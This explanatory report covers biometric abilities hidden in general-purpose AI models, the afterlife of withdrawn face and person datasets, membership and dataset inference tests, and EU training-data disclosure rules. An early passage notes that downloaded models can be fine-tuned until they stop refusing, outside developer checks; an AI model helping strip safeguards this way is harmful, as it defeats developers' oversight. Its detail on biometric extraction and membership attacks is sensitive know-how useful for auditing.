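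A customer of a hosted chatbot sees only its answers, but anyone who downloads a model can extract its embeddings, so a failure in conversation is weak evidence that a downloadable model lacks an ability. Testing only the embeddings can also miss an ability. InternVL3-38B answered 90.1% of the pairs in that set correctly, but its embeddings matched only 47.5% of the same-person pairs at the 1% threshold.

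The best model in that test, an open version of CLIP, matched 96.8% of pairs but only 20.8% when the photos were 30 years apart. Traits were easier to extract. Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings reached 99.9% for gender and 95.8% for ethnicity in four groups, using ethnicity labels from a dataset derived from VGGFace2. The ethnicity result is less impressive than it looks because assigning every face to the largest group would presumably score 76%. Three classifiers scored exactly that on embeddings from SAM, a model built to outline objects.

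When a model refuses to do something it can do, its developer has usually trained it to refuse after the main training. The provider of a hosted model can also close accounts and add checks outside the model, as OpenAI did with a separate classifier that blocks GPT-4o from speaking in unapproved voices. Someone who downloads a model gets it without those checks and can train it further until it stops refusing, without the developer knowing.

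The owner can also add or strengthen an ability with a method called LoRA. This leaves a model's existing weights fixed and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here W is a table of weights in the original model, B and A are two much thinner tables, r is their width, and α is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or less than 1% as many.

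In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to adapt Kimi-Audio, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by training 18 million new parameters on 9 million pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb2 and two other speaker datasets. On VoxCeleb pairs chosen to make language an unreliable clue, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 97.0%, compared with 99.3% for a specialised system. On Chinese clips shorter than two seconds, the adapted model scored 80.9% and the specialised system 78.8%.

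Some of these results are weaker evidence of what the general model had learned. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, a small language model reached an equal error rate of 1.87% after light training, but a specialised speaker model supplied the voice embeddings. For faces, *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) notes that researchers have already used LoRA to adapt CLIP and DINOv2, the image model that BigGait reused for gait recognition. The gains vary a good deal. *FaceLLM* (2025) describes a version of InternVL3 tuned for face tasks that averaged only 74.0% on the Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel face tests, up from 72.1%. Zhang and colleagues raised an open model's score on facial expressions from 53.8% to 68.8%, but this took about 360,000 labelled pictures.

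Testing a hosted model before release can show fairly well what customers will be able to do with it, unless the provider also lets them train it. The same test on a downloadable model shows only the minimum people could do, because they can fine-tune the weights. To learn what else they could do, a developer would have to try fine-tuning the model before releasing it.

### Why dataset rules miss these abilities

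Rules for biometric datasets would cover some of this further training, since Ren and colleagues used datasets made for speaker recognition. The rules would not cover the 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP or the web crawls used to train GPT-4o, because nobody compiled those to recognise people. Developers could remove names from captions, which would probably make a model worse at naming celebrities. But it would do little to stop the model estimating gender or age, which captions describe in ordinary words.

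Captions are not always necessary for biometric abilities either. Sony and colleagues tested DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2 that learned from images without captions or labels. It matched only 15.4% of same-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. But it matched 97.6% of same-eye pairs in one set of iris photos, the best result of any model tested, and between 42% and 52% in a harder set. A complete list of DINO's training images would not have revealed this ability, which the researchers found by testing the model on irises.

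Outsiders cannot always test general-purpose models for biometric abilities. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left commercial models out of their benchmark because the licences of the face datasets did not allow them to use the data with those models. Restrictions on biometric datasets can thus make it harder to find out which general-purpose models have these abilities.

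## What happened to datasets after they were withdrawn

A rule about a biometric dataset can only work if someone can take the dataset out of use. Several creators tried to do this in 2019 and 2020 by taking down large collections of photos or video. Researchers call these datasets withdrawn, a term that also covers datasets whose creators have only asked people to stop using them. Taking down a dataset's website usually had little effect on existing copies, derivative datasets or models already trained on the data.

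### Four withdrawals

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to speed up research on recognising a million people by face. It released a list of a million names, along with about 10 million photos of nearly 100,000 of those people, which it had scraped without asking them. Other researchers could gather photos for the remaining 900,000 names. A team from a joint laboratory of the Chinese company SenseTime used the list to collect about 7 million photos of another 285,000 people.

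Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, investigated the dataset and found that many of the "celebrities" were people whose work put them online. According to his article *Microsoft Celeb*, 798 of those with photos were journalists, and the names included prominent critics of surveillance. The Financial Times reported on the dataset's users in April 2019, and Microsoft took the dataset down days later. A follow-up report, published in The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, listed IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii among the users. Microsoft said it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over". Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought it more likely that the company's lawyers were worried about European data-protection law. Microsoft said it was not aware of any such problem.

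That November, researchers at Microsoft, which had withdrawn the photos, posted a paper that used them for a new purpose. They pre-trained a model to detect facial action units, the small muscle movements that make up expressions, and released a smaller version of the dataset on GitHub.

DukeMTMC is a dataset of video recorded by eight cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014. It shows about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes, and its creators published it in 2016 to test methods for tracking several people from camera to camera. In *Duke MTMC Dataset*, Harvey objected that students could end up in surveillance training data by going to class or into the university's chapel. He found that the dataset's users included Hikvision, Megvii and China's National University of Defense Technology. The creators took the dataset down in spring 2019, though accounts give dates from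 April to 2 June.

Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in a 2019 letter in the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, titled *Video analysis research at Duke*. He wrote that posters around the recording area had told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked. But the project had departed from the guidance of Duke's ethics board by filming outdoors instead of indoors and by making the data available without protections. Tomasi also wrote, "I have never worked on facial recognition." This statement is compatible with Harvey's complaint, because a tracking system has to determine whether two figures are the same person even if it doesn't identify anyone by name.

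The Oxford group collected the face dataset VGGFace2 through Google image search to help face recognition cope with differences in pose and age. VoxCeleb2, EmoVoxCeleb and Kosinski's test of political orientation all relied on it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, count it among the datasets that creators withdrew after Harvey's investigation, but do not record a public reason. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, say the creators withdrew it to prevent potential legal problems.

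Tiny Images was a dataset of 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square, made for research on recognising objects rather than for biometrics. A program had collected the pictures using nouns from WordNet, a lexical database that contains slurs. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the dataset contained racist and misogynistic labels, and that some photos of people had labels such as "rape suspect". By then the paper describing the dataset had more than 1,700 citations, according to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

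The creators withdrew Tiny Images that year, saying that the pictures were too numerous and too small for people to find all the offensive ones by eye. They also asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, a request that Microsoft and the Duke team had not made. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular test sets made from Tiny Images, stayed in use.

### Counting what people used afterwards

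Peng and colleagues measured the effect of the 2019 withdrawals. From their list of 54 face and person recognition datasets, they studied the two most cited that had been withdrawn, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They also studied the most cited dataset on the list, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 collection of news photos that had not been withdrawn.

For each dataset, they searched for derivatives, including models trained on it, and collected the papers that cited the original or a derivative. They found 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW. Because a citation does not prove that a paper used the data, the first author read samples of 276, 275 and 400 papers respectively. A few papers appeared in more than one sample, so the total was 946 different papers. The table shows how sampled papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, used the two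 withdrawn datasets.

| Route to the data in 2020 papers | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Pre-trained model | 26 | 0 |
| Total in the sample | 54 | 73 |
| Estimated total (five times the sample) | 270 | 365 |

The last row follows from the sampling. Peng and colleagues read about one in five of the papers they had collected for each withdrawn dataset, so each use they found stands for about five:

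54 × 5 = 270 and 73 × 5 = 365

Chance could move either estimate by several dozen, since a different random fifth would have given somewhat different counts.

Peng and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because their method missed some papers. They collected papers through derivatives with at least 100 citations, and came across many others that were not on their list. They searched in December 2020, before the year was over, using Semantic Scholar, which does not index every paper. In 42 papers across the whole study, the description was too vague to tell which dataset the researchers had used, or whether they had used one. The counts also leave out use by companies and agencies that never publish.

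The figures are weaker evidence that researchers ignored the withdrawals, because a paper published in early 2020 could have been under review in April 2019, and some researchers may not have heard the news. But an earlier count by the same team, described in Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its withdrawal, at least 116 of which used derivatives.

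The most common way of using MS-Celeb-1M was through a pre-trained model, and deleting the photos would not have affected that model. For DukeMTMC, 63 of the 73 uses came through a single derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, which remained free to download.

The photos themselves were also easy to find. Somebody uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, less than two months after Microsoft removed it. An October 2019 competition at a major computer vision conference gave entrants a 25-gigabyte file of cropped MS-Celeb faces, and Huawei offered a $5,000 prize. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a copy of VGGFace2 called *VGG-Face2*, which was downloaded 226 times in one month. Its description comes from Hyper.AI, a company that also distributed the MS-Celeb torrent. The description gives the number of people in VGGFace2 but cites the paper and release year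 of the older VGG Face, so users might not know which dataset they have or that its creators withdrew it.

### New uses within one family of datasets

Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets and judged that 21 of them enabled a new application that raised ethical questions. Seven added new labels, such as gender, race or attractiveness. Five were cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, and five were versions of LFW with aligned or cropped faces. Peng and colleagues did not claim that making any of these was necessarily wrong.

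DukeMTMC's use quickly shifted from tracking to person re-identification. Tracking systems follow people through continuous video and can use the fact that someone who leaves one camera's view will probably soon reach the next. Re-identification systems can't rely on this because they compare separate pictures that may be far apart in time, which is closer to what the police need when they search for a suspect.

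The original annotations marked where each person stood in the video and which figures were the same person. To make a re-identification benchmark, a program only had to crop out the people and keep their ID numbers. *DukeMTMC4ReID* describes another benchmark made from the same footage and attributes the field's growth to security and surveillance. Other people made versions for groups of people and for personal attributes. Although Tomasi had never worked on face recognition, faces from the Duke footage also ended up in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising low-resolution faces, funded in part by a company that sells video analysis to police forces.

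LFW took longer to gain a new use. Its creators published it in 2007 for research on face verification, when face recognition worked too poorly for most practical uses. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, other researchers released SMFRD, which adds masks to the faces in LFW so that systems can learn to recognise people wearing them. Some people had been wearing masks partly to avoid recognition, and LFW's creators could hardly have planned for a dataset like SMFRD.

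To measure and reduce racial bias in face recognition, researchers made Racial Faces in the Wild from photos in MS-Celeb-1M. They uploaded the photos to Face++, a commercial service run by the surveillance company Megvii, and used its estimates to sort people into four racial groups of 3,000 each. This also gave thousands of people a racial label they had not chosen and gave Megvii their photos.

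### Why licences did not stop this

MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistributing the photos or any derivative. DukeMTMC's licence allowed derivatives if they were non-commercial and kept the same terms. LFW had no licence at all. In 2019 its website added a warning against using the dataset to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for commercial purposes. The warning has no legal force. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems that advertised their LFW scores.

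All four DukeMTMC derivatives that Peng and colleagues checked kept the non-commercial condition, compared with four of seven for MS-Celeb-1M. People who released models trained on MS-Celeb-1M mostly dropped the condition. Of 21 code repositories offering such models, three kept it, nine used standard open-source licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. Peng and colleagues' summary counts the last 18 as commercially licensed, but publishing a model without a licence normally gives nobody permission to use it, although developers could still download and use these models in practice.

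Peng and colleagues also read 14 online discussions about selling products built on models trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use. One participant explained that people assume data licences do not cover models because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of two popular machine-learning toolkits suggested that such use was generally fine but would not give a definite answer. A company that trained a model on MS-Celeb-1M would clearly breach the licence, but it can avoid this and get much the same benefit by downloading a model that a university trained.

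Peng and colleagues propose stewardship, in which somebody stays responsible for a dataset throughout its life. They say creators should state whether their terms cover trained models, require permission for unexpected kinds of derivative, and approve users case by case when the risk is high. Conferences should make researchers name the datasets they used and check whether any had been withdrawn. University ethics boards are a poor substitute, because under American rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying research. But stewardship takes work, and dataset creators told the team that dataset work was already undervalued.

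### A procedure for withdrawing data

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Tiny Images with three other cases. The creators of ImageNet, a huge image collection for object recognition, kept the dataset but removed more than 600,000 pictures in offensive categories of people. MegaFace, a face dataset made from Flickr photos, went offline after a New York Times investigation suggested it might violate an Illinois law on biometric data. Its team wrote on the project website that the project had met its goals and that maintenance would be a burden. HRT Transgender contained links to YouTube videos whose makers had not consented, and its page simply disappeared.

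IBM's Diversity in Faces, a 2019 collection of labelled Flickr photos meant to make face recognition fairer, also led to a lawsuit under the Illinois law. Luccioni and colleagues mention the lawsuit and warn that people who use a dataset with legal problems may become liable too, even if they did not know about the problems.

Of the six creators, only those of Tiny Images told people not to use the data. Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a report with these parts:

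- the reasons for the withdrawal, including who might be harmed
- a plan for ending access, telling users and dealing with derivatives
- a way to appeal
- a timetable
- rules for storing the data afterwards and deciding who may see it
- a check by conferences that new papers do not use withdrawn data

In one hypothetical example, a lab withdraws FaceFeels, a dataset of six million scraped faces labelled by emotion. The lab emails everyone who applied for a copy, asks another site to replace its copy with a notice within 30 days, and allows appeals for 30 days. It can email them only because it kept a list of applicants. The DukeMTMC and LFW teams had no such list, because neither dataset required users to give any details.

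Each dataset would also have a permanent identifier, and a central repository would record its status. Scientific publishing has a similar system for retracted papers, with mixed results. According to *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the research database OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers, yet 212 of the 397 had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may have been criticisms, and the median was one per paper. Researchers would still have to check a dataset's status and act on what they find.

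Some conferences now discourage the use of withdrawn datasets. In November 2021, the computer vision conference CVPR added advice on papers that use them to its *Reviewer Guidelines*. Another page, *About Datasets*, explains a conference policy of this kind. Authors may use withdrawn data if they justify it in detail, for instance because no fair comparison is possible otherwise. Reviewers may not demand results on a withdrawn dataset, which is important because researchers often include an old benchmark only in case a reviewer asks for it.

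### Use and warnings from 2024 to 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Peng and colleagues' count for recent years. The 2023 survey *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. Its search method differed from Peng and colleagues', so the drop from 21 may not be real.

Individual papers show that the data is still in use. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a July survey of methods for hiding identity in photos, lists MS-Celeb-1M, VGGFace2 and MegaFace among the field's main evaluation datasets. In October, *How Private is Private?* (2026) used MegaFace and MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, to compare such methods. It treats MS1MV2 as licensed for research and derivative processing, although Microsoft's original licence prohibited distributing derivatives. The research is meant to protect privacy,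 and the researchers released neither photos nor embeddings.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, checked 16 well-known collections of real faces, three of which had never been public. The original creators no longer offered ten of the other 13, though according to the paper, people often redistribute the unavailable collections online. The three still offered included MS1MV2, which has 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people and was derived from a withdrawn dataset.

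Warnings about withdrawn datasets have not lasted as long as the data. Papers with Code, a popular site that linked research papers to software and datasets, had marked MS-Celeb-1M as deprecated, and that label also appeared in Google's dataset search. Meta, the site's owner, closed it in July 2025. *Papers with Code* (2026), an account by Codesota, a would-be replacement, reports that the pages for 5,628 datasets went offline. The site's underlying data is still public, and the entry *DukeMTMC-VideoReID* on a lookalike site still includes the sentence "This dataset has been retracted." A Hugging Face employee has been rebuilding the leaderboards with AI agents, but it is unclear whether the new site will carry the warnings.

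In December 2024, a German library's research catalogue gave a permanent identifier to a dataset called *Duke*, which has 16,522 images of 702 people. The training part of DukeMTMC-ReID has exactly the same number of images and people. The entry's description does not mention the withdrawal of DukeMTMC.

The German non-profit LAION replaced the dataset it withdrew. LAION-5B was a list of links to more than 5 billion captioned web images, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material, and LAION took the list offline. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, which left out more than 2,000 suspect links that child-protection organisations had helped to identify. Users could continue their work with the new version, so they had less reason to keep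 an old copy than users of MS-Celeb-1M did. But LAION's aim was to remove illegal material, so links to ordinary photos of people who had never agreed to be included remained. Models trained on the old version were unaffected.

### Synthetic faces

Some researchers hope to replace scraped photos of faces with synthetic ones. They train an image generator on real photos, then use it to produce many pictures of each of thousands of people who do not exist. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found 25 such datasets. On five standard tests, face recognition models trained on the best one, VariFace, averaged 95.67% accuracy, compared with 94.70% for models trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of real photos. VariFace is not public, however, and the best public alternative reached 93.52%. CASIA-WebFace is also easy to beat because it has half a million photos from 2014, less than a tenth as many as MS1MV2.

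A generator trained on scraped faces may reproduce some of them. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested six synthetic datasets by comparing every synthetic face with every photo used to train its generator. They examined the 1,500 most similar pairs from each dataset by eye. In all six, they found synthetic pictures that several observers agreed showed a real person from the training photos. The makers of one dataset, DCFace, had already tried to filter out faces too similar to real ones.

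Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also report that almost every synthetic face had a match among the training photos, using a threshold that wrongly matches 0.01% of pairs of strangers. This sounds alarming but proves little. CASIA-WebFace, the source for three of the six datasets, has 494,414 photos, so a face belonging to nobody in the collection would match about

494,414 × 0.0001 ≈ 49

of them by chance. The researchers themselves warn against relying on the scores. Many close matches involved small children, whom face models confuse easily, and some pictures contained no face. The visual comparisons are better evidence, but they only establish that some people were exposed. They give no rate, and later work puts the leakage in a small fraction of the images.

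In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to trace finished face-recognition models back to the real photos behind them. They trained 11 models, each on a different synthetic dataset. Their method identified the synthetic dataset every time, but identified the real collection used to train its generator only six times out of 11. That second result is weak because seven of the 11 generators were trained at least partly on the same Flickr collection, FFHQ, so always guessing FFHQ would have done better. Identifying a collection does not identify anyone in it, although it could show an attacker where to look.

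Even without leakage, a synthetic dataset made from scraped faces depends on those faces. The organisers of a 2024 competition, *SDFR*, argued that synthetic datasets should not rely on large web-crawled collections, since the point of synthetic data was to avoid such collections. Borsukiewicz and colleagues' 2025 review recommends using photos of people who have consented, or no real photos at all.

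### Keeping withdrawn data for audit

Deleting a withdrawn dataset completely would destroy the evidence of what was in it. Harvey could identify the journalists in MS-Celeb-1M because Microsoft had published the names, and Prabhu and Birhane could find the slurs in Tiny Images because anyone could search the labels. Models trained on either dataset may still be in use, and someone trying to explain their errors may need to see the training data. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION's earlier collection, calls closing a dataset after such an audit "often a step backwards" because it does little about the underlying problems. Closing a dataset also leaves people with no official way to check whether it includes their photos.

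Taking down the official copy of a dataset most affects researchers who respect the withdrawal. They can no longer study MS-Celeb-1M, for example, although it is still available by torrent. Luccioni and colleagues therefore suggest keeping withdrawn datasets in restricted storage as research objects, legal evidence and historical records, with published rules on who gets access.

The people in the photos might reasonably object to an archive of a withdrawn dataset. They did not agree to the first copy, and an archive would be another that somebody could steal or put to a new use. Keeping only names, labels and file lists could reduce the risk and still let people check whether they were included, but researchers could not test whether the labels were right or how a model treats the photos. Investigators could also use the full images to test whether a company trained its model on the dataset,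 because many of the available tests run the model on them.

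## Tracing which data went into which model

To find out whether a model's developer used a dataset, researchers can run the model on the dataset's images or follow data lineage, the record of which data went into which later datasets and models. Lineage records can go back many steps, but they are often incomplete because few people who copy a dataset or model have to pass on its history. Running the model needs no help from the developer beyond access to it, but this test works best on models trained on images of few people, and a badly designed test can lead researchers to see a connection that does not exist.

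### Records of datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, reconstructs the history of public training datasets by hand. Its earlier audit covered 1,858 text datasets. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024, including 95 of speech and 104 of video.

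For each dataset, annotators traced the material to its original source through papers, websites and code repositories. They then compared the dataset's licence, in which its creators state what users may do, with the source's terms. The two often conflict because creators attach a permissive licence, or none, to material from a site that restricts commercial use.

| | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|
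| Total length | 775,000 hours | 1.13 million hours |
| Share of the data from YouTube | 69% | 71% |
| Hours with a non-commercial restriction at some source | 78% | 99% |
| Hours where the dataset's licence conflicts with a source's terms | 55% | 65% |
| Datasets with no stated licence or intended use | 14% | 36% |

Until about 2017, most speech data came from phone calls, audiobooks and recruited speakers, but internet video has since overtaken all of these. YouTube's terms prohibit outsiders from crawling the site, even for videos whose uploaders chose a permissive licence. The VoxTube dataset includes only Creative Commons videos, which helps with copyright but not with YouTube's terms.

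Longpre and colleagues blame the conflicts on people who repackage and relicense datasets without passing on the documentation. A developer who reads only the latest licence could easily conclude that commercial use is allowed.

The audit is two years old and covers less about biometrics than its size suggests. Its speech section covers datasets for transcribing speech, so it leaves out collections made for recognising speakers, such as VoxCeleb. The audit also tracks what websites and dataset creators permit, not what the people in the recordings agreed to. A dataset could have consistent licences and still be used for speaker recognition without the speakers' knowledge.

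### Records of models

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these entries to draw family trees from the site's 1.86 million models. A "child" is a version of its "parent" that somebody has adapted, for instance by training it further or compressing it. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and has 147 members across five generations.

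Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. Most changes were towards looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on an adapted model to include its conditions, but most of the Gemma children that changed licence switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. The researchers note that some of these changes may breach the parent's terms. Similarly, most models trained on MS-Celeb-1M dropped its non-commercial condition.

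Documentation also gets shorter as models are adapted. When both parent and child have a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, the child's is about half as long on average. About 30% of adapted models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and a third of all models on the site have no card. The dataset that uploaders record most often is "imagefolder", a generic name that training software gives to any folder of pictures, so the entry doesn't identify the images used.

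*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two steps removed from the original. Anyone who downloads one of these relies on two uploaders in a row to have recorded the data used. The study's model family trees include only the parent models that uploaders declared. Most of the models handle text, so the study is indirect evidence about face and voice models.

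### Testing for one person

Membership inference tests whether a particular item or person was in a model's training data. Most people do not know which of their photos a developer copied, so a test for one exact photo is of little use to them. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) instead tests whether the developer used any picture of a person, based on other pictures of them. Researchers call these tests attacks because an outsider could also use them to expose who was in a sensitive dataset.

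Face and voice models are suitable targets because they tend to separate people a little better if those people were in the training data, even with samples the models have never seen. In *SLMIA-SR*, Chen, Zhang and Song (2023) turned this into a test for speaker-recognition systems:

1. The tester collects several recordings of the person and runs them through the suspect system to get embeddings or similarity scores.
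2. The tester trains a substitute, called a shadow model, on speakers of their own choosing, so they know who was in its training data and who was not.
3. For both groups, the tester measures how similar each speaker's recordings are to one another and how different they are from other people's.
4. A small classifier learns to separate the groups from these measurements. The tester then applies it to the measurements from the suspect system.

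The simplest measurement is the average similarity between all pairs of a person's samples:

s̄ = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j

Here eᵢ is the embedding of sample i. If three recordings have pairwise similarities of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76, the average is 0.80. If the cut-off derived from the shadow model were 0.75, the test would classify the person as being in the training data. Chen and colleagues combined 103 such measurements.

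The test was tried on five systems, each trained on 1,222 VoxCeleb2 speakers, using recordings the systems had not seen. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of people outside the training data, it found 5.6% to 33.8% of the training speakers. With only ten recordings per person, it found 3.8% to 23.6%. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a company left someone out of its training data.

A positive result is much stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how likely it was beforehand that the person's data was used. Suppose a million people tested a system trained on data from 6,000 of them, and the error rates stayed the same. The most successful version of the test would correctly flag about 2,030 people and wrongly flag about 990. The least successful would correctly flag about 340 and also wrongly flag about 990, so about three in four of its positives would be wrong. Someone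 who already has reason to suspect a company can therefore put more weight on a positive result than someone who takes the test out of curiosity.

Newer work extends the idea to synthetic speech. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) considers a public figure who suspects that someone has cloned their voice. The public figure uses their own public recordings to test whether their voice was in a text-to-speech model's fine-tuning data.

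### Why larger models are harder to test

The systems in Chen and colleagues' experiment were trained on data from few people by commercial standards. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models*, measured how much the number of people matters. They trained 180 face models on parts of WebFace4M, a collection of about 4 million web photos of 205,990 people, varying the network size, training method, training length and number of people. For each model, they compared people in the training data with people from the same collection whom they had left out.

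The table shows the AUC for the models they trained longest. Each row covers nine models.

| People in the training data | Best single measurement | Four measurements combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The number of people in the training data affected how hard the test was far more than the network's design did. Longer training made the test easier, but much less so for models trained on many people. A model trained on 100,000 people probably groups a stranger's photos almost as tightly as photos of someone in its training data. The models trained on the most people were also the most accurate, so the models a company would most want to sell are the hardest to test. MS1MV2, the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, has 85,000 people, which puts it between the last two rows.

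The researchers call their figures a lower bound, because a test that used the whole embedding might find more. They could not check whether the results hold for other training collections of this size, because those are not public or have been withdrawn.

### False positives from mismatched data

A membership test needs a comparison group of people who were not in the training data. If that group's samples differ in some other way, the difference can be mistaken for evidence of membership. Öztürk and Marcel estimated the effect for models trained on 100,000 people. Training raised the AUC by 0.21 above chance. Switching the comparison group's photos from front views to a mix of front and side views raised it by a further 0.26, and lowering the quality of their photos raised it by 0.22. An auditor who compared good portraits of the complainants with poor snapshots of strangers could therefore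 wrongly conclude that the complainants were in the training data.

The same problem affects an experiment that Chen and colleagues ran on Microsoft's commercial speaker-recognition service. Microsoft does not disclose its training data, so they assumed that it included the speakers in VoxCeleb2 but not those in a Mandarin dataset. The test separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.85, but it may only have distinguished English celebrity interviews from Mandarin recordings.

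In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) propose checking membership inference results against a blind baseline, a simple classifier that sees the data but never uses the model. They studied two open models that accept audio and have fully documented training data. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, membership inference reached an AUC of 0.94 for one model. The blind baseline reached 0.998 from sound features such as pitch and loudness, because the training and test recordings were so different. The 0.94 is therefore not by itself evidence of serious leakage.

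Membership inference performed near chance, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52, on two datasets where the blind baseline was also near chance. Dong and colleagues found some signal on VoxPopuli, another speech dataset, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.68 for the two models. The signal disappeared when they replaced each speaker with a synthetic voice reading the same words. They concluded that the models remember particular voices together with particular words. That may be right, but the blind baseline scored 0.67 on VoxPopuli, so some of the lost signal could have come from recording conditions.

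Membership inference tests can be ambiguous even with a good comparison group. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) argues that they detect groups of similar samples that a model has memorised, not the exact samples. Someone who lacks the original photos may therefore be able to use other photos of the same face. But a close lookalike in the training data might also produce a positive result for someone who was never in it.

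### Testing for a whole dataset

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a particular collection. *AudioTrace* (2026) distinguishes this from testing whether one person's recording was included, which dataset inference cannot establish because the developer may have used only part of the collection. But dataset inference lets the tester pool evidence from hundreds of people.

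Borsukiewicz and colleagues used this kind of test to trace face models back to synthetic datasets. The tester needs the model's embeddings and a copy of every candidate dataset. From each dataset, the tester takes 500 people, averages their embeddings, and measures how similar 500 other people are to that average. Training pushes different people apart, so the similarity should be unusually low for the dataset that the developer used. To judge what counts as unusual, the tester computes

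z = 0.6745 × (x − m) / d

where x is the similarity for the dataset in question, m is the median for the other datasets, and d is the median distance of those others from m. In an invented case, the dataset scores 0.02 and the others score 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. Then m is 0.11, d is 0.01, and z is about −6. In the real experiment, every training dataset scored below −2.

Comparing the same datasets on every model guards against one kind of false positive, because a dataset with odd lighting or poses would have come out lowest on all the models, not only on the one trained on it.

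A commercial model would be harder to trace because companies can mix several datasets and add their own photos, while each model in the experiment learned from a single dataset. The researchers did not test whether the method can tell a dataset from its derivative, such as MS-Celeb-1M from MS1MV2. The method cannot identify a dataset missing from the list of candidates.

### What developers must disclose

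The EU's AI Act is one of two recent laws that require some developers to describe their training data. It requires the provider of any general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission set enforcement to begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

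The summary must include:

- broad size ranges for text, images, sound and video
- the name of each large public dataset, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the others
- whether the provider used licensed data, private datasets from third parties, or data from its own users
- for web scraping, the crawlers, dates and kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content
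- any general-purpose model that the provider modified, with a link to its summary if one exists

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for a modality, such as sound. A biometric dataset can easily fall below that threshold and go unnamed. VoxCeleb2's utterances, at about eight seconds each, total roughly 2,500 hours, so a developer with more than about 84,000 hours of public audio datasets would not have to name it. The list of domains would probably include YouTube, but speakers could not learn from it whether their interviews were in the data.

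The form has a field for why the provider ran its own crawlers, but none for why somebody else compiled a public dataset or whether the model can recognise people. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can check that a provider has filled in the form properly but will not check whether the provider used a specific work.

Few providers had published the required summary of their training data by January 2026, though the number may have grown since enforcement became possible. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on 242 points. The summary for the Swiss model family Apertus scored 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33%. In response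 to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3, a model adapted from an earlier one, did not describe the earlier model's training data.

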